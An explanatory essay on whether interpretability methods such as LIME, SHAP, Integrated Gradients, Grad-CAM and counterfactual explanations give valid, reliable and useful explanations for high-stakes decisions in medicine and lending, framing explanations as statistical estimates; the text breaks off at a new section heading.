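# Are explanations of machine learning models valid, reliable and useful enough for high-stakes decisions?

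## What do interpretability methods produce, and what would make an explanation valid, reliable and useful?

A machine learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples. Developers supply past cases with known outcomes, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs fit those outcomes, so nobody writes the rule by which the model recognises pneumonia or refuses a loan. The model may predict well even if its developers cannot explain how it reaches a particular output. Interpretability research, which many researchers call explainable AI (XAI), develops methods that aim to let people understand how a model produces its outputs. A method can be a procedure or a restriction on the model's form. An explanation is what the method produces, such as a score for each item of input, a heatmap laid over an image, or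 sometimes a sentence.

Chest X-rays show why people want explanations. In 2020, researchers and radiologists were reporting models that detected COVID-19 accurately in radiographs. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) applied explanation methods to such models and found that they relied on confounding factors rather than on disease in the lungs. If most of the positive images come from one group of hospitals and most of the negative ones from another, any mark that identifies the hospital will predict the diagnosis. The models looked accurate but failed in new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues add that a good score on outside data does not guarantee that a model relies on pathology, so explanations are needed alongside accuracy figures to check what it relies on.

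### What different people want explained

Engineers at a hospital considering a model of this kind would want to know whether it responds to disease or to a shortcut. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, heatmaps for one classifier highlighted the lower lungs and the margins of the heart, which are clinically relevant, but also heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations on the film. *RoentMod*, a tool that edits X-rays, allows a more direct check. It adds a synthetic disease to a real X-ray that had none, and the engineers measure how much the model's estimates change for each condition, including those that were not added.

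*"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) says that a doctor whose system warns of possible heart failure will want to see the relevant factors in order of importance, how the patient's prognosis compares with that of other patients, and some idea of how it would change if certain factors did. Because the doctor makes the final decision, an explanation should also support what *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) and much other work call appropriate reliance, which means following the model's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

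A regulator asks more about the system than about the patient: how it works, what data it was trained on, and what medical practices it embodies. These questions call for formal documentation, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that this may conflict with the simplicity end-users want.

According to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), an explanation could help someone who was refused a loan understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show what they could change to get a different result next time. Applicants may also want to know the system's purpose. *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of what people without AI training need to know about systems that could make decisions about them, includes the intention behind the system among those needs. Feature scores don't reveal that intention.

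*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes local explanations, which give the reasons for one decision, from global explanations, which describe the patterns a model follows in general. The doctor and the applicant need local explanations, the regulator mostly needs global ones, and the engineer needs both. We can therefore judge whether an explanation works only after specifying its user and task.

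### Models people can read, and explanations computed afterwards

One way to get an explanation is to build a model simple enough for a person to read directly. A lender might use a rule that refuses applicants who earn less than £45,000 and missed a payment in the past year. Short rule lists, small decision trees and linear formulas with a few terms are inherently interpretable models, meaning that the model itself is the explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use only such models.

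The alternative is a post hoc explanation, computed after training for a model that was not built to be readable. It has to be simpler than the model to be easier to understand, so it leaves things out, and it may leave out something important.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs checking like any other. Their example is attention, a component of language-processing networks that assigns a weight to each word of the input. Researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation of the output, but later studies cast doubt on that interpretation.

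### What the common post hoc methods compute

Most of the methods below are feature attributions, which give each input feature (such as an income, a word or a patch of an image) a score for its contribution to one prediction.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case. LIME makes many altered copies of the case by removing parts of it at random, such as words from a text or patches of an image, and runs the original model on each copy. It then fits a linear formula with only a few terms to the model's outputs, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the case. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. For a patient whom a model diagnoses with flu, LIME might return sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The formula describes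 the model only for cases similar to that patient, and if the model is highly nonlinear even there, there may be no linear formula that fits.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The players are the features and the payoff is the model's output. Write $F$ for the set of all features, and $v(S)$ for the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. The score of feature $i$ is its Shapley value:

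$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So the formula adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in output from adding $i$.

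Take a model with two inputs, $f(a,b)=ab$, and the case $(1,1)$. One can think of a lender who approves only when income is steady ($a=1$) and the payment record is clean ($b=1$). A model cannot usually run with an input missing, so "absent" needs a stand-in value, and here an absent feature takes the value 0. The reference input $(0,0)$ is the baseline. Then $v(\varnothing)=0$, $v(\{a\})=1\times 0=0$, $v(\{b\})=0$ and $v(\{a,b\})=1$. If $a$ arrives first it adds nothing, and if it arrives second it adds 1. Each order has weight 1/2, so

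$$\phi_a=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=\tfrac12,$$

and by symmetry $\phi_b=1/2$. The two scores add up to 1, the difference between the output at $(1,1)$ and the output at the baseline. Change the baseline to $(0,1)$, an applicant whose record is already clean, and $a$ receives the whole 1 while $b$ receives nothing. Lundberg and Lee's own version replaces the single baseline with an average: $v(S)$ is the output the model would give on average for cases that share the known features, and the scores lead from the model's mean prediction to the prediction for this case.

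Integrated Gradients also starts from a baseline. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one feature changes very slightly, and it can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, yet the move from 0 to 2 changed the output by 1. Their method instead follows a straight line from the baseline $x'$ (a black image, say) to the actual input $x$ and accumulates the gradients on the way:

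$$(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For $f(a,b)=ab$, the gradient with respect to $a$ is $b$, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the line and averages 1/2. Integrated Gradients therefore gives the same scores as Shapley values here, but the two methods can differ. For the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1,x_2)$, at the input $(1,3)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ because $x_1$ is smaller all along the line, while Shapley values split the credit evenly. Both sets of scores sum to 1, the change in output from the baseline, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

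Grad-CAM makes the heatmaps that often accompany medical images. It applies to convolutional networks, which pass an image through successive layers of filters. The last of these layers produces a stack of small grids, each recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) take the gradient of the score for one class, such as "COVID-19", with respect to each grid and average it over the grid to get a single weight. They then add up the grids using those weights and set negative values to zero, which removes evidence against the diagnosis. In the networks they used, the resulting heatmap had 14 by 14 cells for the whole image, which is much too coarse to outline a small lesion on an X-ray. They also note that a heatmap can show where the cat is in a picture without making clear why the network chose "tiger cat".

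A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have changed the output. In Wachter and colleagues' example, a lender refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted the same applicant at £45,000. The method searches for the input nearest to the real one that produces the desired output. Which input is nearest depends on how one measures distance between applicants. There may also be several good answers, and the nearest is not always the most helpful. For example, a smaller loan might be easier to arrange than a 50% pay rise. The explanation describes how the model's output depends on its inputs and, unlike methods that try to read the computation inside the network, requires no access to the network's internals.

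### Validity, reliability and usefulness

All of these procedures return something for any model and any case. Scientists in other fields also have to ask whether the results from their instruments deserve belief. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) takes from political science short versions of the two standard tests, "can it be repeated?" for reliability and "is it right?" for validity, and illustrates them with measurements of a person's height. Each reading is the true height plus an error, $\hat h_n=h+\epsilon_n$. If the errors vary little, the readings agree with one another and the instrument is reliable. If the errors average out to zero, the readings centre on the true height and the instrument is valid, at least in this simple case. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of using language models to grade text, makes the same distinction between random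 and systematic error.

An explanation, like a measuring instrument, is valid for a stated quantity. Measuring a person in the same shoes every day gives the same reading each time. That reading is wrong if we want barefoot height, but it may be right if we are designing a doorway.

An explanation is valid if it is true of what it is supposed to describe. It is reliable to the degree that it stays the same when someone repeats the analysis under conditions that should not matter, such as a new random seed. It is useful to the degree that it measurably improves a person's decisions or task performance beyond what the prediction alone does. A thermometer, for example, can be accurate and consistent without helping nurses treat patients better. Jacobs and Wallach include some of usefulness in validity, but it is better kept separate because an explanation can easily have one of these properties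 without the others.

Software that highlighted both lungs on every X-ray, whatever the model did, would be perfectly repeatable, but it would contain no information about the model and wouldn't help the doctor. A printout of all the network's parameters would be exact and the same every time, but no doctor could use it. Ribeiro and colleagues make a milder version of this point about linear models, which nobody can follow once hundreds or thousands of features contribute.

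Validity without reliability is more contentious. Suppose a lender runs LIME with very few altered copies. The scores might centre on the right values when averaged over a thousand runs, even if one run ranks income first and the next ranks age first. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) repeats the textbook position that reliability is necessary for validity, which would rule out calling this method valid. The disagreement is mostly about whether to judge the method or a single explanation. The method may be right on average, but the applicant gets one letter, based on one run, and that letter may well be wrong. For decisions about individuals, the stricter position seems better.

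An explanation can also be useful without being valid or reliable. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heatmap highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users make better decisions because they trust the heatmaps that look sensible and distrust the ones that don't, even though the highlighted words have nothing to do with the model's computation and would change on a second run. The example is extreme, since a system that could detect the classifier's errors could simply display a warning. But users will perform better whenever sensible-looking explanations accompany correct predictions more often than wrong ones.

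### Faithfulness and plausibility

When an explanation is meant to describe the model, its validity is called faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against confusing the two. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. This may be worse than no explanation, because the judge will believe it describes how the model actually reached its prediction.

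An expert who checks an explanation by eye is judging whether it is plausible, not whether it matches how the model works. A radiologist who finds a heatmap convincing, for example, is comparing it with what radiologists know about lungs. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful to the model would already understand the model and would not need an explanation. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) refers to a neuroscience study in which standard analyses of a brain scan found regions predictive of social emotions in a dead salmon. Similarly, feature attribution and several other interpretability methods can produce plausible-looking explanations for networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing.

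An explanation can also seem implausible but be accurate. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen messages correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction featured the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The explanation probably described the classifier accurately, since "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. An evaluator who graded explanations on plausibility would have given this one a low grade, even though it exposed a fault in the classifier.

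Faithfulness also comes in degrees. A post hoc explanation simplifies the model, so it will deviate from it somewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg expect a search for perfectly faithful explanations to fail, and prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure faithfulness. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available tests rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Reliability has received even less attention, and *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) argues that it should be a core requirement in addition to plausibility.

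### Three levels of evaluation

Much of the vocabulary for testing explanations comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim, who sorted evaluations by how close they come to real use. Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. For example, radiologists might diagnose patients with and without the explanation while the experimenter counts their errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding comparison with how much an explanation written by another human would have helped. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people, but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or predict the model's output from the input and the explanation. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and scores explanations on a formal proxy for quality, such as the number of features they contain. Doshi-Velez and Kim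 thought it most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the type of model.

These levels do not correspond one to one with validity, reliability and usefulness. Only application-grounded evaluation measures usefulness for the actual decision, and it cannot establish faithfulness, because the heatmap with the punctuation marks would pass such a test. Tests without people can examine faithfulness and reliability, but a method that passes them may still not change any diagnosis. Klein, El-Assady and Jäger (2022) argue in *From Correlation to Causation* that an explanation must be both faithful to the model and useful to the human, since people also misread true explanations that they cannot use.

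Most research on explainable AI does not test explanations with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large bibliographic database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested human involvement, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had run some kind of human study. The true share is probably higher. The search looked for phrases such as "user evaluation", so it would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a study with forty radiologists, and an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that one in five had tested with users. But even a tenfold undercount would leave the figure at 7%. The human studies were also often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people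 took part, and many evaluations consisted of asking participants a yes-or-no question about whether they thought the method was explainable, which measures plausibility.

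## What changes when an explanation is treated as a statistical estimate?

When pollsters publish a party's share of the vote, they state which population the number refers to and give a margin of error. Later they can compare the number with an election result. Explanations such as heatmaps and feature scores are also calculated from data, but they usually come with none of this. Several groups of researchers have therefore proposed that interpretability should take its standards from statistics. On this view, an explanation is an estimate, and whoever offers one should be able to state precisely which quantity it estimates, called the estimand, and tell users how far off the estimate might be.

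### From a population to a causal claim

Klein and colleagues describe interpretability as a chain of steps that starts with a population nobody observes in full, such as all the chest X-rays a hospital will ever take. Developers draw a sample from it, train a model on the sample, and query the model. The query is the question an interpretability method is supposed to answer, such as which parts of an image raised the score for pneumonia. The answer, in this case a heatmap, is the explanation. A radiologist then uses the heatmap to make a causal claim, perhaps that the model diagnoses pneumonia from cloudy patches in the lungs.

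Bias can enter at every step. The sample may come mostly from one hospital, and the model's architecture makes it better at picking up some patterns than others. Grad-CAM discards evidence against the diagnosis, and the radiologist may accept its heatmap because it shows what radiologists expect to see. The final claim can therefore be false even when Grad-CAM works as designed. Klein and colleagues don't think this rules out true conclusions, since statisticians regularly reach them with limited and biased tools. But statisticians test their assumptions and report their confidence, and interpretability researchers mostly do neither.

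The first of three questions that Klein and colleagues consider crucial for safety-critical use is what we want to explain. An engineer who asks why the model flagged a particular X-ray only needs an explanation of the model. Someone who wants to learn about pneumonia has to reason from the model to the sample and from the sample to the population. That requires a representative sample, a model that generalises, and explanations of many cases. Averaging heatmaps across patients is also difficult, because the same abnormality appears in different places.

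Klein and colleagues also ask how to evaluate explanations, and want quantitative measures, statements of confidence and hypothesis tests. Such a test could check whether an explanation of a CT scan gives significantly more weight to the left lung than to the right. Finally, they ask how to apply methods known to be imperfect. Linear regression only finds linear relationships, but this does little harm because its users know it. Interpretability methods would need similar published limits. The paper outlines a research programme but leaves open how to put a confidence interval on a heatmap.

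### Explanations as statistics of a function

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, are more exact about what kind of thing an explanation is. An ordinary statistic reduces something complicated to something simple, as the mean does with a million incomes. A trained model is a function $f$, and a statistic of a function takes $f$, a distribution of data $\mathcal D$ and a particular case $x$, and returns a few numbers:

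$$F(f,\mathcal D,x)\in\mathbb R^k.$$

SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM and counterfactual explanations all fit this definition, as do error rates and measures of fairness. So we can't judge whether a procedure's output is useful just from knowing that the procedure is an "explanation method".

Bordt and colleagues judge the statistic by whether it has an interpretation, which it does if it formalises an intuitive concept and the relationship between the two is clear. Nobody can prove this outright, because the intuitive concept is informal, but two kinds of argument come close to a proof. One is to show that several attempts to formalise the concept are equivalent. Turing's definition of computability and two others, for example, turned out to describe the same functions. The other is to list the properties that any formalisation must have and prove that only one candidate has them all.

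Counterfactual explanations pass this test. They answer the question of what would need to change to get a different prediction, and the answer clearly applies to only one applicant. Bordt and colleagues think feature attributions fail the test. These methods are all meant to show which features were important for a prediction, yet they disagree. For a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, for example, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values divided the credit differently, so they can't both be the right formalisation of "importance".

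A defender of SHAP might use the second kind of argument, since Shapley values are the only way to divide a payoff that satisfies a certain list of axioms. But Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, point out that the axioms are about games, and that turning a model into a game is a separate problem. It requires deciding what the model outputs when some features are absent, which the axioms don't determine. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of these methods, cites earlier work that found four different "Shapley values" in use, depending on that decision.

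Bordt and colleagues compare the misreading of feature attributions to the misreading of p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the data observed, if the null hypothesis is true. People often take it for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. But a drug whose trial gives $p=0.03$ can have much more than a 3% chance of being useless. If a company tests hundreds of drugs and almost none of them work, most of those that reach $p=0.03$ may be useless. Scientists make this mistake even though p-values have a precise and correct interpretation. Many feature attributions have no agreed interpretation, so users supply their own. Some have concluded that a classifier is fair because race received a score of zero. Bordt and colleagues recommend measuring fairness directly instead.

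I would qualify this in one respect.

Disagreement among the methods shows that they don't all measure the same thing, but each might still be a valid answer to a narrower question. For example, a Shapley value computed from a fixed baseline is the average change in output when a feature moves from its baseline value to its actual one. This quantity is clearly defined, but doctors and loan applicants rarely ask for it.

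### Queries, candidates and errors

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a framework in which one can calculate how good an explanation is. The analyst makes three choices. The first is a distribution of queries, $\mu$, which fixes the questions an explanation should answer and how much each one counts. The analyst also chooses a set of admissible explanations, $\mathcal E$, such as short rules or linear formulas, and an error measure, $D$. Write $q(f)$ for the model's true answer to a query and $S_e(q)$ for the answer that someone would give on the basis of explanation $e$. The risk of the explanation is its average error:

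$$L(e)=\mathbb E_{q\sim\mu}\bigl[D\bigl(q(f),S_e(q)\bigr)\bigr].$$

The best explanation is the admissible one with the lowest risk.

The lender's model in the earlier example approves an applicant only when income is steady and the payment record is clean. The queries are the model's decisions on the four possible kinds of applicant, which are equally common, and a wrong answer counts as an error of 1. The analyst allows only rules that mention at most one feature. "Approve if income is steady" has a risk of 1/4, because it is wrong only about applicants with a steady income and a bad record. "Approve if the record is clean" also has a risk of 1/4, and so does "refuse everyone", which is wrong only about the applicants whom the model approves.

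This example already shows two of the framework's four failures. Even the best admissible rule is wrong a quarter of the time (misspecification), and three incompatible rules tie for best (non-identifiability). A task is identifiable when the available evidence, however plentiful, singles out one explanation. Allowing rules with two features solves both problems, because "approve if both" has a risk of zero and no other rule matches it. But if steady incomes and clean records always go together among the applicants the analyst can examine, then "steady income", "clean record" and "both" all have a risk of zero. The analyst would need an applicant with a steady income and a missed payment to rule out the first, and one with an unsteady income and a clean record to rule out the second.

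Estimation error comes from chance in the sample. An analyst who looks at twenty applicants may pick the wrong rule, and a different twenty would have led to a different rule. Another failure is a mismatch between the estimand (the quantity being estimated) and the claim, where the number is correct but the conclusion is about something else. For example, researchers may show that a simple classifier can detect a concept in a network's internal activity, and then report that the network uses that concept in its computations. Comparisons with random networks catch many such mistakes.

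Collecting more data reduces estimation error but can't fix non-identifiability. Sosa and Betancourt (2026) give a short proof in *Statistics in the Age of AI*. Suppose two possible states of the world produce the same distribution of data but differ in the quantity we want to know. Any estimator will behave the same way in both, because its data come from the same distribution, so it can't converge to the correct value in both. More computing power doesn't help either. The analyst needs a new kind of data, a stronger assumption or a different target, or else must report every answer that remains possible.

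*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network with one input, $X$, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, $A$ and $B$, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is on. A researcher who holds $B$ at 0 sees that the output still equals $X$ and concludes that $A$ is the mechanism. Another researcher holds $A$ at 0 and concludes that $B$ is the mechanism. A preference for simple explanations doesn't help to choose between these explanations, because they are equally simple and the network is symmetrical.

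A different query does help distinguish the explanations. If we force $A$ to be 1 while $X$ is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that includes only $B$ predicts 0. Forcing $B$ to be 1 rules out the explanation that includes only $A$, which leaves the one that includes both units. This is easy with two units, but in a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

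The framework doesn't tell analysts how to make the three choices, so they could make them to favour the explanation they like. It only requires them to disclose the choices, along with the remaining risk and uncertainty. That disclosure is still useful. If the lender's analyst had to write "I considered only rules with one feature", readers would know not to treat the simplicity of the answer as a finding about the model.

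### Explaining the model and explaining the data

People are especially tempted to make claims that don't match the estimand when they use an explanation of a model to draw conclusions about the world. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) argues that researchers often conflate auditing a model with learning about the phenomenon the model represents.

Shapley values illustrate the difference, because there are two common ways to fill in an absent feature. The interventional version draws its value without regard to the features that are present, while the observational version draws a value that typically goes with them. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The model did not use body mass index (BMI), so interventional Shapley values gave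 BMI no credit. Observational values gave it some, because BMI is correlated with features the model used.

Crediting BMI when the model has no BMI input is a mistake if someone wants to know what changing that input would do to the prediction. But an auditor may want to know whether a lending model that never receives race has in effect reconstructed it from other features, and would therefore look for credit assigned to race.

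Chen and colleagues add two experiments. In the first, they trained a linear model on real loans to predict default, then reset each applicant's features to the average one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional scores. This had to happen, because the interventional score of feature $i$ in a linear model is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the model's output falls when the feature is reset. So the experiment illustrates the difference between the two versions but doesn't really test it.

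In their second, more informative experiment, Chen and colleagues took gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients, chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and defined a simulated drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise, so they knew which genes the scores should identify. Observational scores recovered more of the 40 than interventional scores did, because they spread credit among correlated genes instead of giving it all to the few that the model happened to select. The paper concludes that interventional scores are "true to the model" and observational scores "true to the data", and that neither is right in general.

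### A feature that helps without being related to the outcome

Being true to the data is itself ambiguous, as an example from Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, makes clear. Let $z$ be $+1$ for patients who have a disease and $-1$ for those who don't, and let $d$ be a disturbance that has nothing to do with the disease. The model receives two features and has to predict $y$:

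$$x_1=z+d,\qquad x_2=d,\qquad y=z.$$

The best linear model is $x_1-x_2$, which equals $z$ and is never wrong. It gives $x_2$ as much weight as $x_1$, with the opposite sign. But $x_2$ is unrelated to the disease, so a model with only $x_2$ would do no better than guessing. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. It improves the prediction by removing noise from another feature.

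Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical version. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure rises with age, so a good model subtracts the part that age accounts for. Suppose also that half of all patients have the disease and that $d$ averages zero, so both features average zero. A patient with the disease and $d=3$ has blood pressure $x_1=4$ and age $x_2=3$. The interventional Shapley values for this patient are 4 for blood pressure and $-3$ for age. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives the same scores, and LIME approximately recovers the weights 1 and $-1$. The nearest point on the boundary between the two diagnoses is $(3.5,3.5)$, so the counterfactual explanation also changes the patient's age, raising it from 3 to 3.5.

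All of these outputs describe the formula correctly, but a doctor would be wrong to read "age: $-3$" as a sign that old age protects against the disease.

Looking only at the top-ranked features is no protection. In a noisier version of the example, the disturbances in the two features have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, and Wilming and colleagues' formulas for the best weights give

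$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=-\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}.$$

If $c=0.8$ and $s_1$ is three times $s_2$, the useless-looking feature has 2.4 times the weight of the informative one. Some of this difference comes from units, since measuring age in decades instead of years would multiply its weight by ten.

Wilming and colleagues propose that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome, which would rule out $x_2$. Most of the popular methods they studied violate this condition. The methods that satisfy it all use the distribution of the data as well as the model. One of them scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. For $x_2$, this is the covariance of $d$ and $z$, which is zero.

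Their condition is a reasonable estimand for a scientist looking for features related to a disease, but it would be a poor one for a hospital deciding whether to stop recording age, because the model would get worse without age. Observational Shapley values also assign some credit to $x_2$, reasonably, because $x_2$ provides information about the disease once we know $x_1$.

It is also unclear what it means for a model to "use" a feature. A model's output can change when a clerk enters a different age for a patient but stay the same when the patient actually gets older, because blood pressure rises too and the two changes cancel. Haufe and colleagues apply this point to hiring, where a model that gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex may be exploiting it or removing its influence from another feature. These cases call for opposite responses from a regulator, but the feature score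 is compatible with both, so telling them apart requires knowing how the data were generated.

The example is small and linear, and Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that real suppressors will rarely be perfectly unrelated to the outcome. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) did find that many popular methods performed poorly on a larger, though still linear, synthetic dataset. Haufe and colleagues believe suppressors are widespread in real data, but they support this with examples, not a count.

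### Checking claims about the data

Someone who wants to make claims about the data still needs a way to check them. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery*, Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023) observe that many methods return a result whether or not there is anything to find. An algorithm that sorts patients into five groups will produce five groups even if no real groups exist. They discuss two general checks.

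Data splitting means making a discovery on one part of the data and testing it on the rest. An analyst might select ten genes using the first part, train a model with only those genes, and measure how well it predicts on the second part. Stability analysis means repeating the whole procedure on many random subsamples and keeping the findings that recur.

Allen and colleagues demonstrate both checks on clustering. They grouped 841 book chapters by four authors according to how often common words appeared, and the groups found in 70% of the chapters matched well with those found in the other 30%. They then grouped 761 cancer patients with five types of tumour by gene activity. These groups matched less well, and both checks showed the same two groups overlapping.

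Each check has weaknesses. A different random split may yield different genes, and there is no standard for how well the ten-gene model must predict before the genes count as confirmed. Stability analysis can miss true findings. The lasso, a regression method that keeps only a few features, tends to keep one of several correlated genes and drop the others. Which one it keeps may vary from subsample to subsample, so none looks stable even if all matter. Stability analysis can also let through false findings, because a linear model fitted to a nonlinear relationship may pick the same wrong features every time. Allen and colleagues call stability necessary but not sufficient. They recommend splitting the data at random many times and recording both how often each finding recurs and how well it predicts on the held-out data.

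The suppressor, age, would pass even this combined check. It would appear in nearly every subsample, and models with age would beat models without it on new patients. The check would correctly confirm that age improves the prediction. But the doctor could still wrongly conclude that age is related to the disease, because the check tests only the estimate, not what the doctor infers from it.

### Objections to the statistical view

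Some researchers think the comparison with statistics misses the purpose of explanation, which is to give people answers that suit them. We understand a colleague's decision by asking for reasons, and perhaps we should understand a model the same way. *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (2019) proposes judging an explanation by how effectively and efficiently it gives a user causal understanding, and how satisfied the user is with it. Bordt and colleagues answer that human and algorithmic explanations are only superficially similar, and that algorithmic ones will mostly be useful to experts.

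That answer is not much help to an applicant who has been refused a loan, although Bordt and colleagues think that people without training can understand counterfactuals. Their example of p-values also supports the objection, since it shows that a correct definition doesn't guarantee correct use. Still, user satisfaction can't replace validity, because a convincing explanation may be unfaithful. The objection is best taken as a reason to test both the explanation and what people conclude from it, and the chain that Klein and colleagues describe allows for both tests.

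*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that realists about mechanisms, who believe a network implements one particular algorithm, need identifiability more than anyone because they want the evidence to single out that algorithm. This is its reply to realists who might object that talk of queries and admissible explanations makes the truth depend on the analyst's choices, and it seems right. In the network with two units, there is a fact about how the output is produced, but the first set of queries was too limited to reveal it.

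Others expect better methods to solve these problems without any statistical reform, and better methods can indeed reduce misspecification and estimation error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* responds that many of the improvements so far, such as cross-validation and comparisons with random baselines, were statistical remedies that researchers introduced one case at a time. Sosa and Betancourt also prove that there is a limit to what any method can do with a given kind of data.

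But the limit applies only as long as the kind of data stays the same, and interpretability researchers are unusually well placed to change it. They can set any unit in a network to any value and rerun the network as often as they like, which no one can do with a patient or a population. Better methods may therefore make many claims about models identifiable by querying the models in new ways. But experiments on a model can't supply the evidence needed for claims about the disease or about who will repay a loan.

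## Can feature scores tell us how a model would behave if the input changed?

A loan applicant who learns that income had a large score in a refusal will probably conclude that a different income would have changed the result. People generally take a positive score to mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero to mean that the feature doesn't matter. Lenders encourage these inferences. American lenders have to give refused applicants a list of principal reasons, and they typically fill it with the top-scoring features from SHAP or LIME, according to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues, 2025). Both inferences are about the model, not the world, so experiments on the model could settle whether they are right, but the scores alone usually can't.

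The sign of a feature's score is easy to misread, even with a linear model, where the interventional Shapley value is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. If the weight for income is positive, an applicant with a below-average income gets a negative score for income, even though raising the income would raise the output. The negative score means only that the output is lower than it would be with an average income. A reader who knows the average can recover the weight by dividing the score by the difference, but a nonlinear model may have no single weight to recover.

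### A model with one feature

Suppose a model $f$ has a single feature $x$, the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give the feature a score of $f(1)-f(0)$, because the only feature has to account for the whole change in output.

| Model | Score at $x=1$ | Slope at $x=1$ | Output at $x=1$ | Output at $x=1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
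| $1.5x-x^2$ | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| $x(1-x)$ | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.24 |

The models $x/2$ and $1.5x-x^2$ make the same prediction at $x=1$ and have the same score, but raising $x$ from there raises the output of the first and lowers the output of the second. The model $x(1-x)$ has a score of zero because its output is 0 at both $x=0$ and $x=1$, but it has the steepest slope of the three at $x=1$.

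Models can also behave identically near the input and have very different scores. For example, suppose one model equals $x/2$ everywhere, while another falls in a straight line from 3 at $x=0$ to 0.4 at $x=0.8$ and equals $x/2$ from there upwards. At $x=1$, the first model's score is $0.5-0=+0.5$ and the second's is $0.5-3=-2.5$, but both outputs rise by 0.1 when $x$ moves from 1 to 1.2.

### Why the scores can do no better than guessing

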